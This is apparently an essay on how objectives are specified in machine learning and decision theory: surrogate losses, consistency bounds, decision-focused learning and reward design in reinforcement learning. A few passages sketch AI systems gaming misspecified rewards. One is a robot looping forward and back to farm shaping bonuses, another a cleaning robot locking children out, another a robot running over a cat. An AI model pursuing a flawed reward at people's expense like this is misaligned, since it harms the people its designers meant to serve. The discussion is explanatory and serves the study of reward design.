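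Wald's rules go directly from data to action, without requiring a conclusion about the truth. This matters when a health service has to choose between an old drug and a new one. Suppose a trial estimates the difference in cure rates with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the service requires significance at the 5 percent level, it will adopt the new drug only if that drug's cure rate in the trial is at least 8.2 points higher. If the new drug in fact cures 5 more patients in every hundred, the service will wrongly keep the old one 74 percent of the time and lose an average of 3.7 cures per hundred patients. If it adopts whichever drug did better in the trial, it will lose an average of only 0.8.

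The significance test does better if the new drug is worse. If the new drug cures 5 fewer patients in every hundred, the test loses almost no cures and the simple rule again loses 0.8. Economists often compare such rules by *regret*, the shortfall from the best choice in each state. Savage proposed minimizing the largest regret because he thought Wald's minimax rule was too conservative. Over all possible differences between the drugs, the test's largest regret is about 4.2 cures per hundred patients, and the simple rule's is about 0.85. Manski argues that hypothesis testing does not give satisfactory guidance for decisions, and this example supports him if a cure is worth the same with either drug. Someone who thinks it much worse to harm patients with a new drug than to deny them a better one might still prefer the test.

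Manski's planner must supply a welfare function, just as Wald's statistician must supply a weight function. Manski takes the welfare function as given, but he mentions a 1971 proposal for obtaining one. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch suggested that econometricians interview politicians about imaginary policy choices, much as the consultants did with Mexico's Director of Airports. A health minister, for example, might have to say how many extra cures would justify one more serious side effect.

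## Machine learning: surrogate losses

The program that trains a spam filter almost certainly minimizes something other than the number of mistakes the filter makes. This is true even though the filter's builder wants few mistakes and can count them, and so may feel no need for interviews like Frisch's. Machine learning researchers freely admit this. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) opens by observing that most learning algorithms optimize a surrogate loss that differs from the loss the task calls for.

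The filter gives each email *x* a score *f*(*x*) and blocks the email if the score is positive. In a simple filter, called a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of features, such as how often certain words appear, plus a constant. Training the filter means adjusting the weights, but the number of mistakes is little help in deciding how to adjust them. A slight change to one weight usually moves no email's score across zero, so the number of mistakes stays the same. Because this number is flat almost everywhere and jumps in between, a method that works by moving downhill has no slope to follow.

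*Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) recounts that Johnson and Preparata showed in 1978 that finding the most accurate linear classifier is NP-hard. No known search method is fast on every data set, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that even a much less accurate classifier can be hard to find. Suppose a simple rule, such as "contains *winner* and *free* but not *meeting*," correctly labels 99 percent of the emails. That rule is itself a linear classifier, but finding any linear classifier that labels even 51 percent correctly is still NP-hard in general.

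### Ten cases and three losses

Programs therefore minimize a loss that changes gradually with the score. Let *y* be 1 for spam and −1 for a legitimate email. The *margin* is *m* = *y* *f*(*x*), which is positive when the filter is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. Three common losses are

hinge: max(0, 1 − *m*)

logistic: log(1 + exp(−*m*))

exponential: exp(−*m*)

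Support vector machines use the first, logistic regression the second and AdaBoost the third. All three are convex, so if the score is a weighted sum, a downhill search can't get stuck in a local minimum of the average loss that isn't also a global one. Researchers chose these losses largely because computers can minimize them, much as Gauss chose squared error for convenience and control engineers chose quadratic costs because they could solve the resulting problems.

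Suppose she has ten emails and two candidate filters. Filter A gets nine right at a margin of 1 and one wrong at a margin of −10. Filter B gets seven right at a margin of 1 and three wrong at a margin of −1.

| | Mistakes | Hinge | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One email at margin 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| One email at margin −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 2.72 |
| One email at margin −10 | 1 | 11 | 10.00 | 22,026 |
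| Average for A | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.28 | 2,203 |
| Average for B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 1.07 |

B makes three times as many mistakes as A, but its average loss is lower in all three columns. With logistic loss, A's single bad mistake adds more to the total than all of B's mistakes combined. If that mistake had a margin of −3 instead of −10, A's average would be 0.59, slightly lower than B's.

Any other convex loss that falls as the margin rises would also rank B above A, because its slope never becomes shallower as the margin becomes more negative. A loss that levels off can rank A above B. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) discuss one in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, the sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(*m*), which never exceeds 2. Its average is 0.41 for A and 0.70 for B. But it isn't convex, so a downhill search can get stuck.

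Ranking B first also isn't obviously a mistake. If we read scores as probabilities, a margin of *m* means that the filter gave the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−*m*)), and logistic loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Filter A gave the correct label of one email a probability of about 1 in 22,000. That may not matter to someone who only wants a clean inbox, but it should matter to someone who bets on the probabilities. Logistic loss may be close to what the bettor wants to minimize, in which case the error count would be the surrogate.

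### When a lower loss means fewer mistakes

Researchers who want few mistakes need assurance that minimizing a surrogate will produce few. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe gave the standard answer for two-way classification. They considered a single email with probability η of being spam and asked which score minimizes the expected surrogate loss. A loss is *classification-calibrated* if, whenever η differs from one-half, the lowest expected loss achievable with a score of the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest achievable with any score.

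With exponential loss and η = 0.8, for example, the best score is ½ log(0.8/0.2), about 0.69, and the expected loss is 0.8. The lowest expected loss for a score of zero or less is 1. The minimizing score therefore classifies the email as spam, which is also the choice least likely to be wrong. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative. Hinge, logistic and exponential loss all meet this condition. Bartlett and colleagues also describe a convex, decreasing loss that fails because it has a kink at zero. Under that loss, the best score for an email with a 40 percent chance of being spam is exactly 0, so the filter cannot classify it.

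Their main theorem turns this into a bound. Let R(*f*) be the error rate of classifier *f* and L(*f*) its expected surrogate loss, and let R* and L* be the lowest values that any classifier could achieve. Then

ψ(R(*f*) − R*) ≤ L(*f*) − L*,

where the function ψ depends on the loss. For a calibrated loss, the left side can approach zero only if the error rate approaches R*, so driving the surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum.

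For hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, and for exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²). If a filter's expected hinge loss is within 0.02 of the minimum, its error rate is within 2 percentage points of the best possible. If its exponential loss is within 0.02 of the minimum, the theorem guarantees only that its error rate is within 20 points. With 0.005 in place of 0.02, the bounds are half a point for hinge loss and 10 points for exponential loss. Bartlett and colleagues proved that these bounds cannot be tightened if they must hold for every distribution of data. Tighter bounds are possible when the two classes are almost equally likely in only a few cases.

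The proof finds the best score for each email separately, without regard to the others. This makes sense only if the program can choose any function (strictly, any measurable function). Bartlett and colleagues assumed this to separate the error caused by using a surrogate from the errors caused by too little data or too simple a classifier. With that freedom, a program could give all ten emails a large positive margin, so it would choose neither A nor B. The theorem is almost no help in choosing between just those two. If each email's label is certain, the bound for logistic loss limits B's error rate only to 97 percent and doesn't limit A's at all.

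### When the program can't choose any function

Real programs search a limited class, such as all linear classifiers. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) showed how badly a calibrated loss can perform under that limit. Suppose the filter sees only one feature of each email, a number *x*.

| Emails | *x* | Label |
|---|---|---|
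| 49 | 0.01 | Spam |
| 49 | −0.01 | Legitimate |
| 1 | −1 | Spam |
| 1 | 1 | Legitimate |

A filter that blocks every email with a positive *x* gets 98 out of 100 right. Suppose a program starts with a score of zero for every email and gives *x* a small positive weight. For each unit of weight, the margin rises by 0.01 on those 98 emails and falls by 1 on the other two, so the margins fall by 1.02 in total and the average loss goes up. A small negative weight lowers the loss, so the filter with the lowest logistic loss blocks emails with a negative *x* and gets 98 out of 100 wrong. The same thing can happen with any convex loss, however rare the emails that the first filter gets wrong, if *x* is close enough to zero for the rest.

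Ben-David and colleagues obtained a guarantee on the error rate by assuming that some linear classifier separates most cases by a margin. If every case lies within a distance of 1 from the origin, and some line has all but 1 percent of the cases on the correct side and at least 0.1 away from the line, then minimizing hinge loss gives an error rate of at most 11 percent. Under these conditions, no convex loss can guarantee an error rate below 5.5 percent, and with exponential loss the rate can be 12.5 percent or more.

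Since 2022 Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong have developed bounds that take the class of classifiers into account, which they call *H-consistency bounds*, where H stands for the class. Zhong's thesis collects many of them. The thesis argues that the older kind of consistency is not relevant when a program learns from a restricted class. The new bounds compare a classifier with the best one in its own class:

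ψ(R(*f*) − R° + M) ≤ L(*f*) − L° + N.

Here R° and L° are the lowest error rate and the lowest surrogate loss in the class, and ψ can now depend on the class as well as on the loss. M and N are *minimizability gaps*. N is the lowest average loss that a single classifier in the class can achieve, minus the average loss from picking the best classifier in the class separately for each email. M is the same quantity for the error rate.

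These gaps can greatly weaken the bound. In the example with 100 emails, the program finds the linear filter with the lowest logistic loss, so L(*f*) − L° is zero. But N is about 0.69, so the bound still allows an error rate of 99.9 percent. The gaps vanish in some cases. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) notes that they do so when the problem is realizable, which roughly means that some classifier in the class fits it perfectly. Zhong writes that, in general, the gap is a property of the class and the data that one cannot hope to estimate or minimize.

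For linear filters whose weights and constant can be any numbers, the new bound is the old one rearranged, because the best score for a single email is the same as with no restriction. It is a new result when the class limits the scores. For instance, if the constant in a linear filter must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the hinge bound becomes twice as loose, so a total of 0.02 allows 4 percentage points of error instead of 2. Zhong also derives bounds for neural networks with one hidden layer and for classification into many categories.

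Smooth losses such as logistic loss are easier to minimize than hinge loss, but Zhong shows that near zero their bounds shrink only with the square root of the surrogate loss. In *Linear-Core Surrogates*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) removed this trade-off with a loss that is a straight line between margins of −1 and 1 and curves smoothly beyond them. Its bound shrinks in proportion to the loss, as the hinge bound does. In a test on small photographs with corrupted labels, it outperformed cross-entropy, the multi-category version of logistic loss, by 2.6 percent. The new loss is still convex and still ranks filter B above filter A.

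### When mistakes have different costs

All these theorems take the error count as a given objective and connect a surrogate to it. They don't address whether the user wants to minimize the number of errors. Someone who uses a spam filter probably doesn't, because losing a job offer is much worse than seeing an advertisement.

Suppose she considers blocking a legitimate email 20 times as bad as letting spam through. An email arrives that has a 90 percent chance of being spam. To make the fewest mistakes, the filter should block it. But blocking it has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and letting it through has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she would rather see it. She wants the filter to block an email only if the chance of spam is above 20/21, or about 95 percent. A filter with the lowest possible error rate would block every email with a chance of spam between 50 and 95 percent,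 all of which she would rather see.

Her choice of surrogate can make this easier or harder to fix. With logistic loss, the best score for an email is log(η/(1 − η)), from which she can recover η, the probability of spam. If the class of filters is rich enough for the scores to be accurate, she can keep the same filter and block only emails that score above log 20, or about 3. With hinge loss, the best score is 1 for every email that is more likely than not to be spam, so an email with a 55 percent chance gets the same score as one with a 99 percent chance. Hinge loss has the better guarantee for the error count, but logistic loss leaves her more room to adjust the filter when the error count isn't what she wants to minimize.

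She could also retrain the filter with a loss that counts each blocked legitimate email 20 times. Either way, she has to supply the 20 herself, because a margin measures how far a score is from zero, regardless of how much the email mattered. Filter A's mistake at −10 may have been on a trivial newsletter.

### Learning for the sake of a decision

Sometimes the user can write down how bad a mistake is, because the prediction feeds into a calculation whose objective she already has. For example, a navigation app predicts the travel time on each road and then picks the fastest route. Engineers usually train the predictions to minimize squared error. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) proposed training them on the quality of the resulting decision instead. Their *SPO loss* measures how much worse the chosen option actually is than the best one. For the app, this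 is the actual travel time of the chosen route minus that of the fastest route.

Suppose the highway will take 30 minutes and the back road 35. One model predicts 36 and 34, so a driver who relies on it takes the back road and loses 5 minutes. Another model predicts 10 and 60. Its errors are much larger, but the driver takes the highway and loses no time. The SPO loss is 5 for the first model and 0 for the second, whereas the sums of squared errors are 37 and 1,025.

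The SPO loss has the same defect as the error count, because small changes in a prediction usually leave the decision unchanged. Elmachtoub and Grigas, who show that the error count is a special case of the SPO loss, therefore derived a convex surrogate, SPO+. It is never smaller than the SPO loss, and hinge loss is a special case of it. For the two roads, SPO+ is the larger of 0 and 5 − 2*g*, where *g* is the number of minutes by which the model predicts that the highway is faster. SPO+ is 9 for the first model and 0 for the second.

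They also proved a consistency theorem. Minimizing SPO+ also minimizes the SPO loss if the program can choose any function, the costs are spread continuously and symmetrically around their average, and the best decision for the average costs is unique. Squared error has this property too, so the theorem is no reason to prefer SPO+ over it. The reason has to come from how the losses perform when the model is too simple for the data, which they tested in experiments.

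In the main experiment, a traveler crossed a grid of 25 points joined by 40 road segments, from the northwest corner to the southeast. Each segment's cost depended on five features through a polynomial, and Elmachtoub and Grigas varied its degree from 1 to 8. They trained linear models with SPO+, squared error and absolute error, which fit the true costs less well as the degree rose. For comparison, they also trained random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curved relationships. They used 100, 1,000 or 5,000 training examples, repeated each setup 50 times and measured the SPO loss on 10,000 new cases.

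When the degree was 1 or 2, the three linear methods performed about equally well, with squared error slightly better when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ was generally the best. Random forests matched it only with 5,000 examples, and with 100 they were almost always the worst. A second experiment, choosing a portfolio from 50 assets, gave similar results, though the degree had to be higher before SPO+ did better than the other methods. All the data were artificial, and the researchers controlled how badly the linear models fit, so the experiments are better evidence of when SPO+ helps than of how often real problems meet those conditions.

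Liu (2026) explains this pattern in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on the methods that grew out of this work. A loss based on decisions discards most of the information in the data because it depends only on whether a prediction changes the choice. This is useful when the model can't fit everything and should concentrate on cases where a small error would change the choice. When the model can fit the truth, discarding information slows learning, and ordinary prediction may do better.

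Decision-focused learning brings the training loss closer to the app's objective but does not change that objective. An app that minimizes average travel time would still choose the highway for the driver with a flight to catch, perhaps more reliably than before.

### Predicting the next word

The language models behind chatbots are first trained on a surrogate that is much further from its purpose. The model reads a passage, assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and incurs a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. If that probability was 25 percent, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. This is cross-entropy again, with tens of thousands of categories instead of two.

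The loss is a good measure of how well a program predicts text, but people who ask a chatbot a question usually want a true or useful answer, and a likely continuation can be neither. Suppose that in the training text, 60 percent of the sentences that name Australia's capital say Canberra and 40 percent say Sydney. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 60 percent and Sydney 40 percent would have the lowest possible average loss on these sentences, 0.67. A model that gives Canberra 99 percent and Sydney 1 percent would have a loss of 1.85, even though Canberra is the correct answer.

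Developers know this, so they train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments, and test it on tasks such as writing code. They minimize the prediction loss first because text is plentiful, every prediction can be checked against the actual next word, and the model has to learn a great deal about grammar, facts and reasoning to predict well.

In *Model-Based Deep Learning*, Shlezinger, Eldar and Boyd (2022) write that decision rules are often tuned on a surrogate for the objective used to evaluate them. The evaluation objective may combine several aims or, as in medical imaging, require human experts to inspect the results. For a spam filter, researchers can prove how the surrogate relates to the evaluation objective, because the error count can be written as a formula. To prove a similar bound for a chatbot, they would need a formula for how far its answers fall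 short of what people wanted.

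## Reinforcement learning: the reward function

What people want is easiest to write as a formula when they want money. In many of the decision problems that Richard Bellman and the engineer Ronald Howard studied in the 1950s, each step's reward was a sum of money, so nobody had to invent it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who write programs that learn by trial and error, kept the mathematics but usually had to make up the rewards themselves.

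### Howard's taxi driver

Howard's 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* includes a problem about a taxi driver who works in three towns. After each trip he can cruise for passengers, wait at a taxi stand or, except in town B, wait for a radio call. His choice affects both what he earns on the next trip and where it takes him. Bricker's *MDP* (2001) works through the problem's figures, which are expected profits on the next trip.

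| Town | Cruise | Taxi stand | Radio call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8 | $2.75 | $4.25 |
| B | $16 | $15 | |
| C | $7 | $4 | $4.50 |

Cruising pays best for the next trip in every town, but a driver who always cruises averages $9.20 a trip, while a driver who always goes to the stand averages $13.34. Most passengers at the stands want to go to town B, so the driver who uses the stands starts 86 percent of his trips there, where fares are much higher.

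Howard's driver maximizes profit per trip. Bricker objects that trips take different amounts of time, and adds figures for waiting and driving. To earn the most per hour, the driver should cruise in town A and use the stands elsewhere. He then makes 19 cents less on an average trip, but his trips are shorter and his hourly income rises from $21.50 to $21.57. The difference is tiny, but someone who measures rewards in money still has to decide whether to count them by the trip or by the hour.

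A board game also comes with an obvious reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero received 0 until the end of a game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A household robot's work has no obvious reward. Nobody knows how large the penalty should be for "scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork," an example from the computer scientist Michael Littman and his colleagues, so the designer has to pick a number.

The program usually doesn't know the reward function when it starts. Rawat explains that it learns from samples, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The objective is fixed, but the program has to discover which actions produce high rewards. This differs from the uncertainty Russell wants machines to have, because an ordinary learning program treats each reward it receives as correct by definition.

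### A task that no reward expresses

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward is a good way to describe any goal or purpose. If he is right, every goal has a reward that describes it well, though designers may still choose a bad one.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this by imagining that Alice has a task in mind and Bob will maximize whatever reward she writes. They asked whether Alice can always convey her task with a *Markov* reward function, which depends only on Bob's latest state and action, and proved that she can't always do so. In their simplest counterexample, two states have the same two actions, and Alice wants Bob to take each action in exactly one state.

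For example, suppose a robot walks back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and on each visit leaves the lamp in that room on or off. Alice wants exactly one room lit and doesn't care which. The robot's state is the room it is in. Let K₁ and K₀ be the rewards for leaving the kitchen lamp on and off, and H₁ and H₀ the rewards for the hall lamp. If the robot starts in the kitchen and the discount factor is γ, a policy that earns K in the kitchen and H in the hall is worth

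K + γH + γ²K + γ³H + … = (K + γH)/(1 − γ²).

Alice therefore needs K₁ + γH₀ and K₀ + γH₁ each to be greater than both K₁ + γH₁ and K₀ + γH₀. This is impossible because the first two totals have the same sum as the last two.

Tasks like this are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an algorithm, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

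Alice can solve her problem by including the other room's lamp in the state, so that the robot sees both lamps. She can then give the robot a reward of 1 whenever exactly one lamp is lit. Whether a reward can express her goal depends on what she puts in the state. It can also depend on where the robot will work. Abel and colleagues found tasks that have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

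### The axiom about time

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences among histories (sequences of observations and actions) and among lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility. The change in utility after each event can then serve as a reward, but calculating it might require remembering everything that has happened so far.

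A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Let *t*·A mean that the event *t* happens and then the history A follows. In terms of utilities, the axiom says that for every *t*, A and B,

u(*t*·A) − u(*t*·B) = γ(*t*) [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(*t*) is between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on A or B. An earlier event can thus shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse their order. Suppose an evening at the opera is worth 10 to someone and an evening at the cinema 4. If she first has to wait an hour, and γ for the wait is 0.5, the difference between the two evenings falls from 6 to 3. If γ is 1, the difference stays at 6. She should then be indifferent between a coin toss that gives her either a wait and the opera or the cinema at once, and one that gives her either the opera at once or a wait and the cinema.

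Alice's preferences about the lamps break this rule. After the robot leaves the kitchen lamp on, she prefers the hall lamp off, and after it leaves the kitchen lamp off, she prefers the hall lamp on.

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward expresses a set of preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy all five axioms. The preferences also determine γ.

Some reasonable goals violate the older axioms too. Suppose a taxi company wants a cab to earn as much as possible while averaging no more than one complaint a day. A short shift earns $120 and leads to one complaint on average, and a long shift earns $300 and leads to two. The company prefers the short shift because the long one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the cab goes out. The company expects $150 and one complaint from the long shift, and $60 and half a complaint from the short shift, so it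 prefers the long shift. Mixing each option with a day off has reversed its preference, which the independence axiom forbids.

The best plan is to toss a coin between the long shift and a day off. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a constrained goal may require a policy that uses chance in this way, whereas for a scalar reward there is always a best policy that doesn't. The expected reward of a coin toss is the average of the rewards for its two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both.

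In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate proved that scalar Markov rewards cannot express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks. Modal tasks, as they call them, concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the hypothesis rules out goals with incomparable options, such as the two apartments, neither of which outranked the other. Sutton's hypothesis is therefore false as a claim about every goal people have, but Bowling and colleagues' theorem shows that it holds for people whose preferences satisfy the axioms.

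### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), Sutton and three colleagues made the bolder proposal that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. A squirrel that minimizes hunger, for example, needs perception to identify good nuts and memory to find the ones it has buried. A kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness needs to understand language, and needs social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess.

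Silver and colleagues distinguish this claim from the reward hypothesis, which says that rewards can express all goals. Their claim concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing one goal, and they expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. If so, designers can be careless about the reward and still get a capable machine, but what it does with its abilities will depend on the reward. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness might lock the children out because that is easier than cleaning up after them.

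In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that an intelligent agent needs a separate reward for each objective. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem also covers special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answered that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They also pointed out that weighted sums can miss good compromises, as in the example of the town choosing between housing and parks.

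Their most practical argument for keeping the parts of a reward separate is that people's priorities change. Suppose a family's robot has learned to clean at night from a reward that combines speed and quiet, and then a baby arrives and quiet matters much more. If the robot received only the total, it can't identify which of its routines were quiet, but if it kept separate records, it can switch to a quieter one immediately.

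Vamplew and colleagues also argued from biology. An animal has to respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days, so they concluded that it could not combine the two in one signal. This argument is weaker because, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* notes while also rejecting the reward hypothesis, a designer can deal with changing weights by including the context in the state. A scalar reward could then give food little weight when an animal is well fed and a lot when it is starving. A family could likewise include the baby in the robot's state, though the robot would need to have practiced with both sets of weights.

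In 2022 Shuwa Miura proved that lists of Markov rewards can express strictly more tasks than a single reward can. Bowling and colleagues accept this, but note that the extra tasks break at least one of their axioms. So the disagreement is partly about whether someone who breaks the axioms has a legitimate goal or is confused. The taxi company doesn't seem confused about complaints. But an agent with several rewards still has to choose one action, and Vamplew and colleagues assume that it has some measure of utility for trading off its objectives. They would mainly combine the objectives later, and in more ways than a weighted sum allows.

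Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a language for describing preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behavior the same way. Developers who train programs on human judgments usually ask people to compare pairs of results, then fit one scalar reward to their answers. *LEMUR* (2026) instead describes a method that collects feedback on each objective separately, learns a reward for each, and trains a set of policies on all of them.

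### Rewards that help a program learn

A reward that expresses the task exactly may be nearly useless for learning. A robot rewarded only when it reaches its charging dock may wander for hours without a reward, and so learn nothing about which way to go. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. Abel and colleagues call these smaller rewards "bread crumbs."

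Intermediate rewards meant to guide a robot can change its task. Suppose the robot is two steps from its dock, reaching the dock gives a reward of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. To encourage progress, the designer adds a reward of 3 for every step toward the dock and nothing for a step away. The robot now does best by stepping forward and back forever, collecting 3 every other step.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, and for each move from *s* to *s′* adds the bonus

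F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Over a whole sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

Every term except −Φ(*s*₀) cancels, provided that the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. The total bonus therefore depends only on where the robot starts and is the same for every policy. The designer could set the potential to −3 times the number of steps left. A step forward from the starting point then earns 3.3, and a step back loses 2.4.

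| Robot's behavior | Reward only at the dock | With 3 for each step forward | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the dock | 9 | 14.7 | 15 |
| Steps forward and back forever | 0 | 15.8 | 6 |

With the potential-based bonus, going to the dock is better by 9, as it was without any bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of bonus preserves the best policy in every environment. A designer who doesn't know how the robot's actions lead from state to state should therefore use a potential-based bonus. But the theorem guarantees only that the best policy for the original reward stays the best. If the designer forgot to penalize the robot for running over the cat, that policy may include running over the cat, and shaping will help the robot learn it sooner.

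Many designers work less carefully than this. In a survey Serena Booth and colleagues published in 2023, 92 percent of reinforcement learning practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent said their rewards were suboptimal. The researchers also watched experts write rewards for a simple task. The experts tended to judge how good each action was in each state, although the program would maximize total reward. Some of their rewards described the wrong task. People who reward a learning program by hand have a similar difficulty. Abel and colleagues cite a finding by James MacGlashan and others that such people respond to the program's whole policy and not only to its latest action, much as an owner stops praising a dog for sitting once it always sits.

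Practitioners who expect their rewards to be suboptimal revise them after watching the results, as control engineers revise a quadratic cost. This works only if the designer can see the harm in time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives conditions under which a written reward is safe only if it contains a prohibitive amount of information about the true reward. The amount depends partly on how likely a capable agent is to bring about whatever outcome it pursues.

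### Inferring the reward from behavior

Russell proposed in 1998 that a program could infer a reward function by watching someone who already behaves well. He called this *inverse reinforcement learning*, and he and Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Its forerunners include Kalman's inverse problem and, in econometrics, John Rust's study of bus engine replacements. Rawat treats inverse reinforcement learning and this branch of econometrics as ways of solving the same problem, and has written a companion survey about it with Rust.

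Many rewards explain the same behavior. A reward that is always zero explains any behavior, because it makes every policy equally good. To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell proposed finding one that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin, while favoring simple rewards. This gives a definite answer, but people's rewards need not be simple.

Shaping makes the problem worse, because a potential changes the rewards without changing the best policy. In the simplified version of Rust's problem, giving low-mileage engines a potential of 1 and high-mileage engines 0 produces a second set of rewards with the same best policy.

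| Engine and action | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Low mileage, keep | 1 | 0.45 |
| Low mileage, replace | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| High mileage, keep | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| High mileage, replace | −0.5 | 0.4 |

A manager with the original rewards dislikes paying for a new engine but wants to have one, while a manager with the shaped rewards seems to enjoy replacing worn engines. Both keep low-mileage engines and replace high-mileage ones. Even if their choices are partly random, as in Rust's model, they are equally likely to replace an engine at any given mileage, so we couldn't tell them apart however many records we had from this garage.

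Rust avoided the ambiguity by fixing the discount factor in advance and assuming that a replacement costs the same whatever the mileage of the old engine. This rules out the shaped rewards, under which the manager loses 0.6 by replacing one engine and gains 0.4 by replacing another. The assumption about cost is plausible for a bus company, because a new engine has a price. An equally plausible assumption is harder to find for someone looking after a child or choosing a career.

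The ambiguity matters when circumstances change. Suppose the supplier starts sending refurbished engines, half of which are no better than high-mileage ones. A manager with the original rewards should stop replacing engines, because a worn engine is worth 2.00 to him if he keeps it and 1.95 if he replaces it. A manager with the shaped rewards should go on replacing them. An observer could therefore tell which rewards the manager had by watching what he did after the change. Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh have studied this approach, called repeated inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches the same person carry out several tasks.
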